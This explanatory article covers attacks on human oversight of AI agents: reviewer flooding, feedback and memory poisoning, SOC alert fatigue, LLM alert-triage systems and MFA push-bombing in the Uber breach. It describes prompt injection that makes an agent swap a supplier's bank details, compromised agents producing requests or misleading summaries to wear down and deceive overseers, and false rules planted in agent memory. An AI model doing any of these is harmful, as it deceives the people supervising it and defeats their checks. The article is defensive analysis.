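# Flooding human reviewers and poisoning human feedback in AI agent oversight

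## How people supervise AI agents and how that supervision is attacked

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Agents can delete files, move money or publish private data by mistake, so the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve, correct or rate what the system does. The European Union's AI Act treats effective human oversight as a main protection against the risks of such systems.

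Human supervision of AI agents depends on people who can read only so many messages in a day and who believe much of what they read. An attacker can send reviewers more than they can examine, so that a harmful item gets through among the harmless ones. If the system learns from feedback, an attacker can also change how the agent behaves by supplying false feedback. Security researchers have described both dangers, but the evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from overload and skewed feedback that nobody intended.

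*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three older practices. In aviation, an operator steps in to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, a person must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person provides labels and corrections that become training data. The user of an AI agent now fills all three roles at once, usually while trying to finish other work.

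### One agent through a working day

A hypothetical company uses an agent to process expense claims. Overnight, the agent works through the previous day's submissions. It extracts the amount, date and merchant from each receipt, compares them with the travel policy, and pays small, ordinary claims without human approval.

A finance officer opens forty alerts about expense claims, including two receipts with the same number, a hotel above the nightly limit, and a claimant whose bank details changed last week. The agent has already processed these claims, and the alerts don't delay any payments. The officer has to decide which alerts deserve a closer look, and most turn out to be harmless. If she skips the one that matters, the money is already gone and she gets no sign that she missed it.

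Later in the morning she reviews the claims that the agent may not pay without approval. The company has set an approval gate for any payment above €500, which means the agent's action waits until someone allows or refuses it. Passing a claim to her this way is called an escalation. Each escalation reaches her as a permission prompt, a message with the claimant's name, the amount, a short explanation and buttons to allow or refuse the payment. The agent wrote the explanation, so unless she opens the receipt herself, she is judging only the agent's account of the claim.

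In the afternoon she gives feedback. The agent refused a taxi fare because the receipt was missing, and she overrules it because the company doesn't require receipts below €20. She also marks several of the morning's alerts as mistaken.

The effect of her correction depends on how the company has built the system. It may settle the taxi fare without changing the agent. The software may instead write a rule about small taxi fares into the agent's memory, changing how the agent handles all later claims of that sort. Or the supplier may collect corrections from all its customers and train the next version of the model on them, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The button looks the same in each case, and the officer may not know which system she is using.

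Agents that keep what they learn are already among the common designs listed in *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the software security foundation OWASP. The guide calls them "self-learning and adaptive agents" and gives the example of assistants that adjust to a user's feedback. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes an industry drive to adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model. He adds that this moves the risks of training from a controlled pipeline into the running product. Even if nobody calls it training, the expense officer may therefore be training the agent every afternoon.

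### What each attacker needs and gains

Reviewer flooding means deliberately sending reviewers so many alerts or requests that they examine each less carefully. The attacker needs a way to add items to the queue. With the expense agent, they could submit claims from an employee account, either their own or a stolen one. They could also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document that the agent will process, if those instructions can make the agent raise requests of its own. The attacker does not need to have the officer's password or persuade her of anything.

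Flooding works because the officer's time is limited. If she has two hours for approvals, she can give forty requests three minutes each, but four hundred requests only eighteen seconds each. She could keep to three minutes and leave 360 claims waiting, but colleagues who want their money would complain. She could also ask for a rule that automatically approves the most common type of claim. Hurried reviews or the new rule may let an attacker's bad claim through, and the delay helps an attacker who only wants to stop the company's payments.

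Flooding usually gets the attacker a single action that should have been blocked, or an alert that nobody reads in time. The payment may be impossible to recover, but the agent itself is unchanged, and once the queue is back to forty, the officer can in principle review as carefully as she did before.

Feedback poisoning means supplying false ratings, labels, approvals or corrections to change what a system learns. The attacker must control a source of feedback that the system accepts and learns from, such as a reviewer's account or a large number of customer accounts. If an agent uses each correction only to settle the current claim, a false correction wins that claim but doesn't affect later ones.

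When the system does learn from human judgements, the attacker gains more, and the gain lasts longer. A false rule about taxi receipts applies to claims the attacker never touched, and it still applies after the company closes the attacker's account. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, draws the same contrast between instructions hidden on a web page, which have a transient influence, and corrupted memory, which can affect other sessions and other users. Poisoning is also harder to repair than flooding, because the company has to work out which of its own records of human judgement were false, rather than re-examine a few days of payments.

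Flooding reviewers can also poison the feedback an agent learns from. If the agent learns from approvals, every claim the officer approved in eighteen seconds is stored as an example of a good claim, so a one-day flood has a lasting effect on the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop of this kind, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight, though they present it as a possibility, not something observed. An attacker can also use the same false identities for both attacks. Franklin and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one actor runs many false identities, and note that these could both overwhelm a verification process and distort feedback or rankings.

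### How the threat lists describe these attacks

Threat T10 of the 17 in OWASP's guide, "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", covers attacks that exploit the limits of human thinking or compromise the means people and agents use to interact. OWASP associates it mainly with systems of many agents, where requests for intervention exceed what the available people can handle, leading to rushed approvals and less scrutiny.

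The guide gives three scenarios for T10. In one, reviewer flooding, the attacker piles up tasks, artificial deadlines and complicated decisions until tired reviewers approve too quickly. In another, the attacker compromises the interface and hides critical information from the reviewer. In the third, the attacker introduces small inconsistencies over time until people no longer know when to trust the system. The last two don't require a high volume of requests, so T10 covers more than flooding, and a defence that only shortens the queue would not address all of it.

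T15, "Human Manipulation", covers attacks that exploit users' trust in an agent. People who talk to an agent directly grow less sceptical of it, so they are more likely to believe what an attacker makes it say. In OWASP's main example, invoice fraud, a hidden instruction makes a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user, relying on the assistant, sends the money. In a second example, a compromised assistant presents a malicious link as a security update. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that turn a compromised agent against its own user "agent-mediated deception".

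Adding reviewers would help against flooding (T10), which leaves the officer too little time to check, but would do little against manipulation (T15), which gives her false information. Even with a whole morning to review a single invoice, she could pay the wrong account if she read only the agent's summary.

OWASP's list of seventeen threats has no separate entry for feedback poisoning. Some scenarios under T1, "Memory Poisoning", are close to it. In one, an attacker keeps reinforcing a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory records chartered flights as free. In another, an attacker gradually trains a security system to classify malicious activity as normal. Under T6, OWASP also mentions attackers who manipulate an agent's mechanisms for improving itself. Neither entry distinguishes false human judgements from other false data. This seems to be a gap, because a company can check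 a forged price against its price list, but a rating from an authorised user is an opinion, and there is often nothing to check it against.

Some of the guide's remedies are also in tension with each other. For T10, OWASP suggests automating low-risk decisions and keeping people for high-risk anomalies. But its remedies for other threats include human confirmation of high-risk actions and manual review of AI-generated code that runs with elevated privileges, which both give reviewers more work. OWASP acknowledges the problem in at least one place, where it notes that a second check on AI-generated knowledge would run into the same limits of scale as T10.

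In December 2025 the foundation also published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners, according to OWASP (2025). Its ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos summarises it as attackers exploiting people's excessive trust in an agent's output, through deception, emotional manipulation or sham explanations, to obtain unsafe or fraudulent approvals. In his example, a poisoned entry in an assistant's memory influences how it verifies the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment.

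ASI09 is therefore closer to T15 than to T10. None of the ten titles mentions overload or fatigue, although Sotiropoulos names "scaling human oversight" among the new risks from agents. A reader who knew only the shorter list could easily conclude that the danger is reviewers' gullibility and overlook the number of requests they face.

Franklin and colleagues study online content built to mislead the AI agents that visit it. They sort these traps by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the dynamics among many agents, and the human overseer. In the last kind, the human-in-the-loop trap, the attacker takes over the agent in order to attack the person supervising it. The agent might generate output designed to cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated requests without reading them. Or it might present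 a highly technical, harmless-looking summary that a non-expert would probably authorise.

The evidence for this last class is thin. Franklin and colleagues call human-in-the-loop traps "more theoretical" than other traps and the deliberate targeting of overseers "largely unexplored". They cite one incident report, in which invisible text led AI summarising tools to repeat ransomware commands as repair instructions, and one argument by other researchers that injected instructions could make agents insert phishing links. Franklin sounded surer on X, where he wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The two statements can both be true if a single example of deception counts for the whole class, but the paper offers no demonstration of an agent wearing a reviewer down with requests.

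All of these threat lists record what experts consider possible and serious, but they do not measure how often attacks occur or succeed. OWASP's scenarios for T10 and T15 are hypothetical.

### Why attention fails

Reviewers can fail even without an attacker. People who watch for a rare event, such as an officer whose alerts are nearly all harmless, become worse at noticing it the longer they watch, however diligent they are. Habituation is a separate effect in which people, even when rested, stop noticing a message that has appeared many times without consequence. Mitchell and colleagues report both effects among people who work with automated systems. Vigilance falls with extended use, and users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent going stop paying close attention to what they approve.

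Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong, affects how people judge the requests they do read. The officer may pay a claim because the agent wrongly recommends it, or fail to act on a plainly odd receipt because the agent raised no alert. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own, and a permission prompt that includes a recommendation shows them the agent's decision first.

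Supervising an agent is also hard in itself. To judge one step properly, an overseer has to keep in mind the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done, while new material arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers who supervise coding agents trust the agent to follow its stated plan and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are sensible most of the time, but an attacker can design an attack to exploit them.

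In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness of the situation decay, so that the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. They also argue that overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports. They describe the evidence that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents as still emerging. In the expense office, after a year of approving summaries, the officer may not have checked a receipt against the policy by hand for months. If four hundred requests arrive one morning, she has to do it quickly and out of practice.

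## Security operations centres: too many alerts to read

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. SOCs had more alerts than they could read long before anyone supervised AI agents, so there is more research on their analysts than on people like the expense officer. The overload in this research is accidental, caused by detection tools that raise too many alerts. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, classroom experiments and replays of recorded attacks.

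### What an analyst does with an alert

Detection tools check network activity against a set of rules and raise an alert when something matches, for instance when one user logs in from Seattle and Moscow within two hours. A central system, the SIEM (security information and event management), collects the alerts, combines related ones and puts them in a queue. A tier 1 analyst takes each alert and either escalates it to a more experienced analyst, who investigates, or closes it as harmless, after which it might not be reviewed again.

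To judge an alert, an analyst needs information that the alert doesn't contain. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who interviewed 21 SOC staff for *99% False Positives*, describe analysts asking whether the activity is still going on and what programs were running on the server. The analysts look for answers in logs and in their own knowledge of the network, which is often out of date. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unfamiliar traffic that the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain either. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone.

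Analysts also face conflicting pressures. Some SOCs judge them by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks worry about fines and looking incompetent, so their analysts tend to pass on anything suspicious and leave the customer to sort it out.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in "The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection" (2000). In "Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity" (2022), Erbacher complains that researchers have forgotten it.

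Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, 20 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it raises an alert on one harmless event in a thousand.

- Real alerts: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alerts: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

The detector correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless events, yet 98% of its alerts are false. At ten minutes each, the day's alerts take about 170 hours to read, a full working day for 21 analysts. Catching all 20 malicious events would barely help, because about 98% of the alerts would still be false. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could raise false alerts on no more than about one in 55,000 harmless events.

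If an attacker causes another 1,000 false alerts, the share of alerts that are real halves to 0.9% and the time needed to read them all doubles to about 336 hours. The detector still catches the same 18 malicious events, but an analyst has to read twice as many alerts to find them.

Erbacher applies the argument to the 2.5 terabytes of traffic that one organisation actually handled each day in 2011. He assumes that a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of network packets and that an analyst can check twelve alerts an hour, and concludes that the organisation would need about 147,000 analysts to cover all its shifts. The figure is implausibly high partly because he counts every packet as a separate event, and he concedes that the problem is smaller for tools that examine whole sessions. He also quotes an industry survey in which 37% of large companies received more than 10,000 alerts a month, or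 about fourteen an hour. That is much more manageable, although the respondents considered 52% of those alerts false and 64% redundant.

Such figures are hard to compare because researchers define "false alarm rate" differently. Axelsson used it for the share of harmless events that raise an alert, which is 0.1% in the example. Others use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is 98% for the same detector. Erbacher found papers that included missed attacks in the formula. A SOC therefore can't use a low rate in a product description to predict how many false alerts it will get unless it also knows the definition and the number of events.

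Real alerts can be much rarer than in the example. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, so an analyst there would read about 10,000 alerts for each real one.

### What analysts say about false alerts

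The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of the team's alerts were false positives and said the team still had to look at them. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper about an AI system that sorts alerts, cites this estimate as a false-positive rate from empirical studies.

In most of those false positives, the detector had worked correctly. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from what one of them called "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched something that the organisation had a legitimate reason to do. For example, rules that look for outdated versions of Java fire constantly at companies that knowingly run them. Another interviewee had a customer who sold "drop tables", a kind of folding table. Every sale set off an alert, because "drop table" is also a command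 for deleting part of a database. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because it also caught real attacks. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove benign triggers, because someone still has to know what each customer legitimately does.

Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. Their estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent reported 1 real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200. Eighteen thought that automated systems could not do the first analysis alone.

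The samples are small and not random. Senior staff forwarded the survey and helped arrange the interviews, and five of the seven SOCs in the interviews were in the United Kingdom. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that SOC staff don't see false positives as a significant problem. The studies may disagree partly because some analysts don't count benign triggers as false positives.

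### The Target breach

In 2013 attackers broke into the American retailer Target's network and installed malware to steal customers' card data. Months before, Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye, and the system raised a high-risk alert about the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues, who retell the case from earlier accounts, say this was not unusual, because SOCs that see many false positives don't trust a tool to act without a person.

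The breach was a real attack, but it was not reviewer flooding. Nothing in this account suggests that the attackers raised other alerts to hide the important one. Wei and colleagues use the case as an example of alert fatigue. That is plausible, but the account establishes only that people received the warning and didn't act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues write only that the team "might" have been sceptical of the alert.

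The case shows that a second reviewer is not enough if that reviewer ignores the alert. The analysts in Bangalore did what a tier 1 team should do.

### Experiments with false alerts

*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) presents a web application for testing whether false alerts make analysts worse at finding attacks. Interviews can't show this, and the application lets researchers test it without access to a real SOC. Participants see alerts about "impossible travel", meaning that one account has logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. They decide whether to escalate each alert, using a playbook that lists travel times and innocent explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country. The set contains 30 real alerts and 43 false ones, which Roden and Layman based on alerts at their own university.

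Layman and Roden (2023) reported the main experiment in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They analysed results from 51 volunteers, recruited mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, who each judged 50 alerts. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers did not know the proportion or learn whether their answers were right.

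| Result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All alerts judged correctly (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The second group's higher proportion of false alerts could explain the fall in precision in the second row without any decline in judgement. Participants were right equally often in both groups. If people with the first group's average accuracy had judged the second group's alerts, only about 31% of their escalations would have been real. The paper's abstract describes the fall as "47% lower precision", but it is 47 percentage points, or nearly 60% in relative terms.

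People in the second group took 40% longer than those in the first to review the same number of alerts. Layman and Roden suggest that this group put more effort into checking because so few alerts were real, or saw too few real ones to learn what to look for.

The experiment found no significant difference in the share of real alerts people escalated, the result that matters most for safety. However, people in the second group had only seven real alerts each and escalated a smaller share on average (69% against 78%), so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Layman and Roden also cite an experiment with phishing emails in which detection got worse, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Their own experiment did not test overload, since everyone had the same 50 alerts and enough time to read them all.

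Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) came closer to studying overload in *SAIBERSOC*, a method for testing a SOC by inserting artificial attacks into its traffic. They gave 124 students, in 63 small groups, 50 minutes to find the attacks amid recorded background traffic on a real university SOC system. About half of the groups used the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 14% of the active rules. These rules reported policy matters such as chat software use and were unrelated to either attack.

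One attack imitated the Mirai botnet and raised several high-priority alerts. Similar shares of the groups reported it, 31% with the default rules and 39% with fewer rules. The other attack exploited a mail server and raised one high-priority alert. It was reported by 28% of the groups with the default rules and 55% of those with fewer rules. The rate roughly doubled; the paper's "three times more likely" is a ratio of odds. Groups that found an attack investigated it about equally well under either set of rules.

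Irrelevant alerts therefore seem to hide the quiet attack but not the noisy one, which is what an attacker who floods reviewers would hope for. The participants were students who knew there was at least one attack to find, so we can infer little about professionals from the percentages. The comparison between the two groups is more useful because only the rules differed.

Turning off irrelevant rules was safe in this experiment because the researchers knew which attacks were coming, which a real SOC doesn't. Ndichu and colleagues report that tired analysts adopt blanket suppression rules or skim by severity, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can use. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions also accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

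### Noise that an attacker makes on purpose

Security researchers call deliberate alert floods "informational denial-of-service", and *RADAMS* (2021) proposes a strategy for managing alerts and analysts' attention during one. The proposal shows that researchers take the threat seriously, but it is not evidence that attackers carry out such attacks. Neither the interviews and experiments above nor the Target breach involved an attacker who raised false alerts to distract analysts.

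The evidence that deliberate flooding is a serious threat is therefore indirect. Loose rules are easy to set off, as the furniture seller found by accident, and students missed a quiet attack more often when irrelevant rules were active. An attacker could also trigger alerts that look like the attack they want to hide, unlike the policy alerts in Rosso and colleagues' experiment. That ought to make a deliberate flood more effective than an accidental one, but these studies don't measure by how much.

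### Language models that sort alerts

When people can't read all the alerts, software can read them first. Older systems score or group alerts by a fixed procedure. A language model can work more like a tier 1 analyst, reading an alert, searching the logs for related activity, and closing or escalating the alert with a written reason.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening, 20 of them on language models and other generative AI. Few of the studies had evidence from working SOCs, and most used public benchmarks, simulations or small artificial datasets. The survey lists resistance to attackers as a persistent gap.

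In *CORTEX*, one of the more optimistic results, Wei and colleagues divide the work among several AI agents. One decides what kind of behaviour the alert concerns, others gather evidence from company systems, and another writes the verdict. The system escalates the alert if any of the specialised checks finds cause for concern. Wei and colleagues compared it with a single agent that had the same tools, using investigations from real companies. With several agents, the F1 score for alerts that needed action, which combines missed threats and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

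Four of the CORTEX paper's seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor. The results table has no separate figure for missed threats. The paper computes its false-positive rate over alerts that the system judged harmless, where an error is a missed threat, but elsewhere treats the number as a rate of false alarms. A SOC could not work out from these results how many real attacks CORTEX would dismiss as harmless.

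Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) focus on missed attacks in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, and gave language models 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of which came from the attack. They compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

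The best of the five was also the simplest, in which the model makes a few searches and decides. More elaborate methods used up to six times as much text and did worse. Tsegai and colleagues read through the records of the investigations and found several reasons:

- The models treated an empty search as a sign of innocence. With a method that searches step by step, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when they returned something.
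- Asking a model to review its own decision made matters worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
- The models investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closing it ends the review.

Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the failures resemble those of a hurried analyst, and a SOC that used any of the five models would have closed at least 91 attack alerts without showing them to anyone.

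Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than the models needed before. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

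That is a large improvement, but the attack alerts were not very varied. All but five came from two kinds of scanning, in which an attacker probes a website for weaknesses. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an intruder gaining higher privileges. The researchers had also studied the failures on these alerts before designing the system. AIDA missed one of the 20 attack alerts in a second recorded attack, which had 337 alerts in total.

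Chen, Long and Wang (2026), two of whom work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, tested a system called *REFINE* on alerts from a working SOC. It uses analysts' past decisions to write instructions for an AI agent, and accepts only instructions that would have missed no threat in a sample of earlier alerts. If it finds none, the alerts go back to people. On later alerts, the chosen instructions again missed nothing in three of four categories, but in the fourth they caught only 80.7% of threats, despite their perfect record on the earlier sample. Each category had just 150 test alerts, and one category had only five threats.

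A less drastic option is to let the model help the analyst without deciding anything. In a small user study in *ContextBuddy* (2025), people who received AI-selected context judged 86.5% of alerts correctly, compared with 65.4% for people working alone. They also took less time per alert, 142 seconds instead of 187. Another version of the assistant, which participants always used last, did not improve accuracy. This kind of help lets analysts read each alert faster but doesn't reduce the number of alerts.

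### Whether sorting removes the bottleneck

The work left after automatic sorting depends on how rare real alerts are. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, 18% of the alerts came from an attack, far more than the 1.8% in the worked example or the 0.01% in the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, about 1.2%. Nobody has shown that its error rates would stay the same elsewhere, but if they did, the results would be as follows.

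| Queue | Alerts to read | Real alerts among them | Share real | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, unsorted | 1,018 | 18 | 1.8% | 170 hours |
| Worked example, sorted | about 29 | about 17 | 60% | 5 hours |
| 100,000 alerts with 0.01% real, unsorted | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 16,667 hours |
| 100,000 alerts with 0.01% real, sorted | about 1,180 | about 10 | 0.8% | 197 hours |

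Sorting nearly eliminates the bottleneck in the worked example. In the larger SOC, it saves almost 99% of the work, but analysts still face over a thousand alerts a day, hardly any of them real, which is roughly the situation in the worked example before sorting. The base-rate problem therefore remains after sorting, and the sorting itself would cost about $11,000 a day.

Some errors also become harder to find, because a real alert that the software closes never reaches the queue, where an analyst might have noticed it. To find these errors, people have to check a sample of closed alerts, as Chen and colleagues propose to do after deployment. If only one alert in 10,000 is real, even a large sample may contain no real alerts.

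Analysts who check alerts after the software has filtered them don't recover the real ones it closed, and they may dismiss others. If AIDA passes on 97% of real alerts and an analyst recognises 85% of those, close to the median in Layman and Roden's experiment, together they catch about 82%. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the same effect in a mathematical model, even without fatigue. In this model, analysts who review every alert cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5% because they wrongly dismiss some real attacks. The software's written reasons might help analysts judge better or persuade them to agree too easily, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test how analysts would use them.

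Automatic sorting should still make crude flooding much harder. At AIDA's measured error rate, an attacker who raised 1,000 ordinary false alerts would add about 12 to the analysts' queue and about $110 to the bill. A more careful attacker would raise alerts that the software tends to escalate, or try to influence the evidence it reads. Wei and colleagues name prompt injection as a weakness of systems like theirs, and Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could corrupt the evidence. Neither team tested its system against someone trying to fool it.

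## Login approvals: repeated requests until someone accepts

Attackers flood people with approval requests, and the best-documented cases involve logins rather than AI agents. An attacker who has stolen a password triggers one request after another on the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Security specialists call this "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing", and it helped an intruder get into Uber's internal systems in 2022.

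### What the approval was meant to prove

Anyone who steals a password can use it, so many organisations also require a second kind of proof of identity, such as possession of the user's phone. This is called multi-factor authentication (MFA). In one common form, the user types a password, the login system sends a notification to an app on their phone, and they press "approve".

Login approval relies on the person typing the password also holding the phone. If a thief types the password, the notification still goes to the real user, who can let the thief in by pressing the approve button. Nothing connects that button to the screen where the login began, so an approval proves only that someone with the phone pressed the button.

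*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that an attacker who has a user's password can generate hundreds of login requests in a short time. The user may accept one by accident, to stop the notifications, or because they assume one of the requests is their own.

In a flood of login requests, every request the attacker sends is bad, so the user should refuse them all, but the attacker succeeds if the user accepts even one. In a flood of expense claims, by contrast, the attacker hides one bad claim among many harmless ones.

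### The Uber intrusion

On 19 September 2022, four days after announcing a security incident, Uber described the attack in its *Security update* (2022). The company was still investigating. The attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests blocked the attacker at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

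From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained greater access to tools including G-Suite and Slack. They downloaded some internal Slack messages and accessed or downloaded information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold card numbers and trip histories.

Outsiders had feared much worse. The day after the announcement, *Massive Data Breach at Uber* (Schneier, 2022) quoted a security engineer who had corresponded with the apparent intruder as calling the breach "a total compromise, from what it looks like".

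Uber believed the attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that extorted large companies. In August 2023 a London jury found that Arion Kurtaj, an 18-year-old member of the group, had hacked Uber, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Prosecutors put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million. Kurtaj was not fit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had carried out the hacks, according to City of London Police.

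Some of the best-known details come only from the intruder. Vice's *The Uber Hack Shows Push Notification 2FA Has a Downside* reported his claim that he contacted the employee on WhatsApp, posing as an Uber IT worker, and said the employee needed to grant him access. The employee supposedly gave in after an hour of pestering. Uber's statement doesn't mention the hour or the message. Tech Newsday's *Uber worker allegedly gave password to an IT impersonator* (2022) reported that the intruder also claimed to have talked an employee into revealing the password, but Uber thinks he probably bought it.

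The WhatsApp story is plausible because other attackers did the same. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that these groups sent employees floods of login requests, sometimes late at night. In a few cases, the attackers also posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the requests. The Board does not say that this happened at Uber.

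If the requests alone wore the contractor down, this was the simplest form of reviewer flooding. If someone posing as an IT worker persuaded the contractor, it was also deception. The flood made that deception easier, because a person whose phone has buzzed for an hour has good reason to believe a message from IT about it.

### How often people accept

Microsoft saw about 6,000 such attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022), Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try.

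An attacker who has many users' passwords can succeed without sending anyone repeated requests. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of accepting a single request, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Cisco, which sells a competing login app called Duo, catalogued 15,000 attacks of this kind between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them, according to Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA*. That rate is five times Weinert's figure for Microsoft users, but the two aren't directly comparable because his covers only the first request and an attack may include several.

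Most of the people who accepted had received between one and five requests, IT Brew reports. The attackers often sent requests between 8 and 9 a.m., when many people are catching up with work on their phones, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

"Fatigue" is therefore a misleading name for many of these attacks. Someone who approves ten genuine logins every working day gives about 2,500 approvals a year, and a false request during work hours looks much like the rest. Habit and confusion explain an acceptance after two or three requests better than exhaustion does. An attacker can also exploit approval fatigue that the user's ordinary work has already caused.

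Users also accepted false login requests in a quarter of the cases that Cisco's security staff handled in the first three months of 2024, according to IT Brew. This figure doesn't show how often such requests succeed, because organisations mostly call in these staff after something has gone wrong.

### Copying a number from the login screen

The main repair is number matching, which changes the approval as follows:

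1. Someone enters the correct password, and the login screen shows a number.
2. The login system sends a request to the user's phone, and the app asks for the number.
3. The user reads the number on the login screen and types it into the app.
4. The system allows the login only if the numbers match.

A user who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't accept a request in the middle of the night just to make the notifications stop. Sending more requests doesn't help the attacker, because each comes with a new number. In Microsoft's version the number has two digits, so a random guess would be right about once in a hundred attempts.

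Number matching doesn't depend on users becoming more careful. It connects the phone to a particular login screen, which the bare button never did.

The evidence that it works is encouraging but thin. Weinert wrote that in live customer environments, number matching and additional context "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled". He gave no figures for customers or attacks, Microsoft was promoting its own product, and we can't tell how much each measure contributed. The claim is still believable for simple floods, since the user can hardly approve by accident.

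Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for notifications from its Authenticator app, as ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reported. The change took effect on 8 May 2023, according to TechPlugged's *Microsoft unveils new 2FA security feature that’s less annoying*. Even so, Cisco Talos (2025) ranked repeated requests as the second most common type of attack on MFA in 2024.

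The "additional context" Weinert mentions is the approximate location of the login attempt and the name of the application. These details help a user who reads them, but an attacker can disguise the location. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes attackers who used commercial services to connect from places near their targets, to avoid triggering the "impossible travel" alerts that security operations centres rely on.

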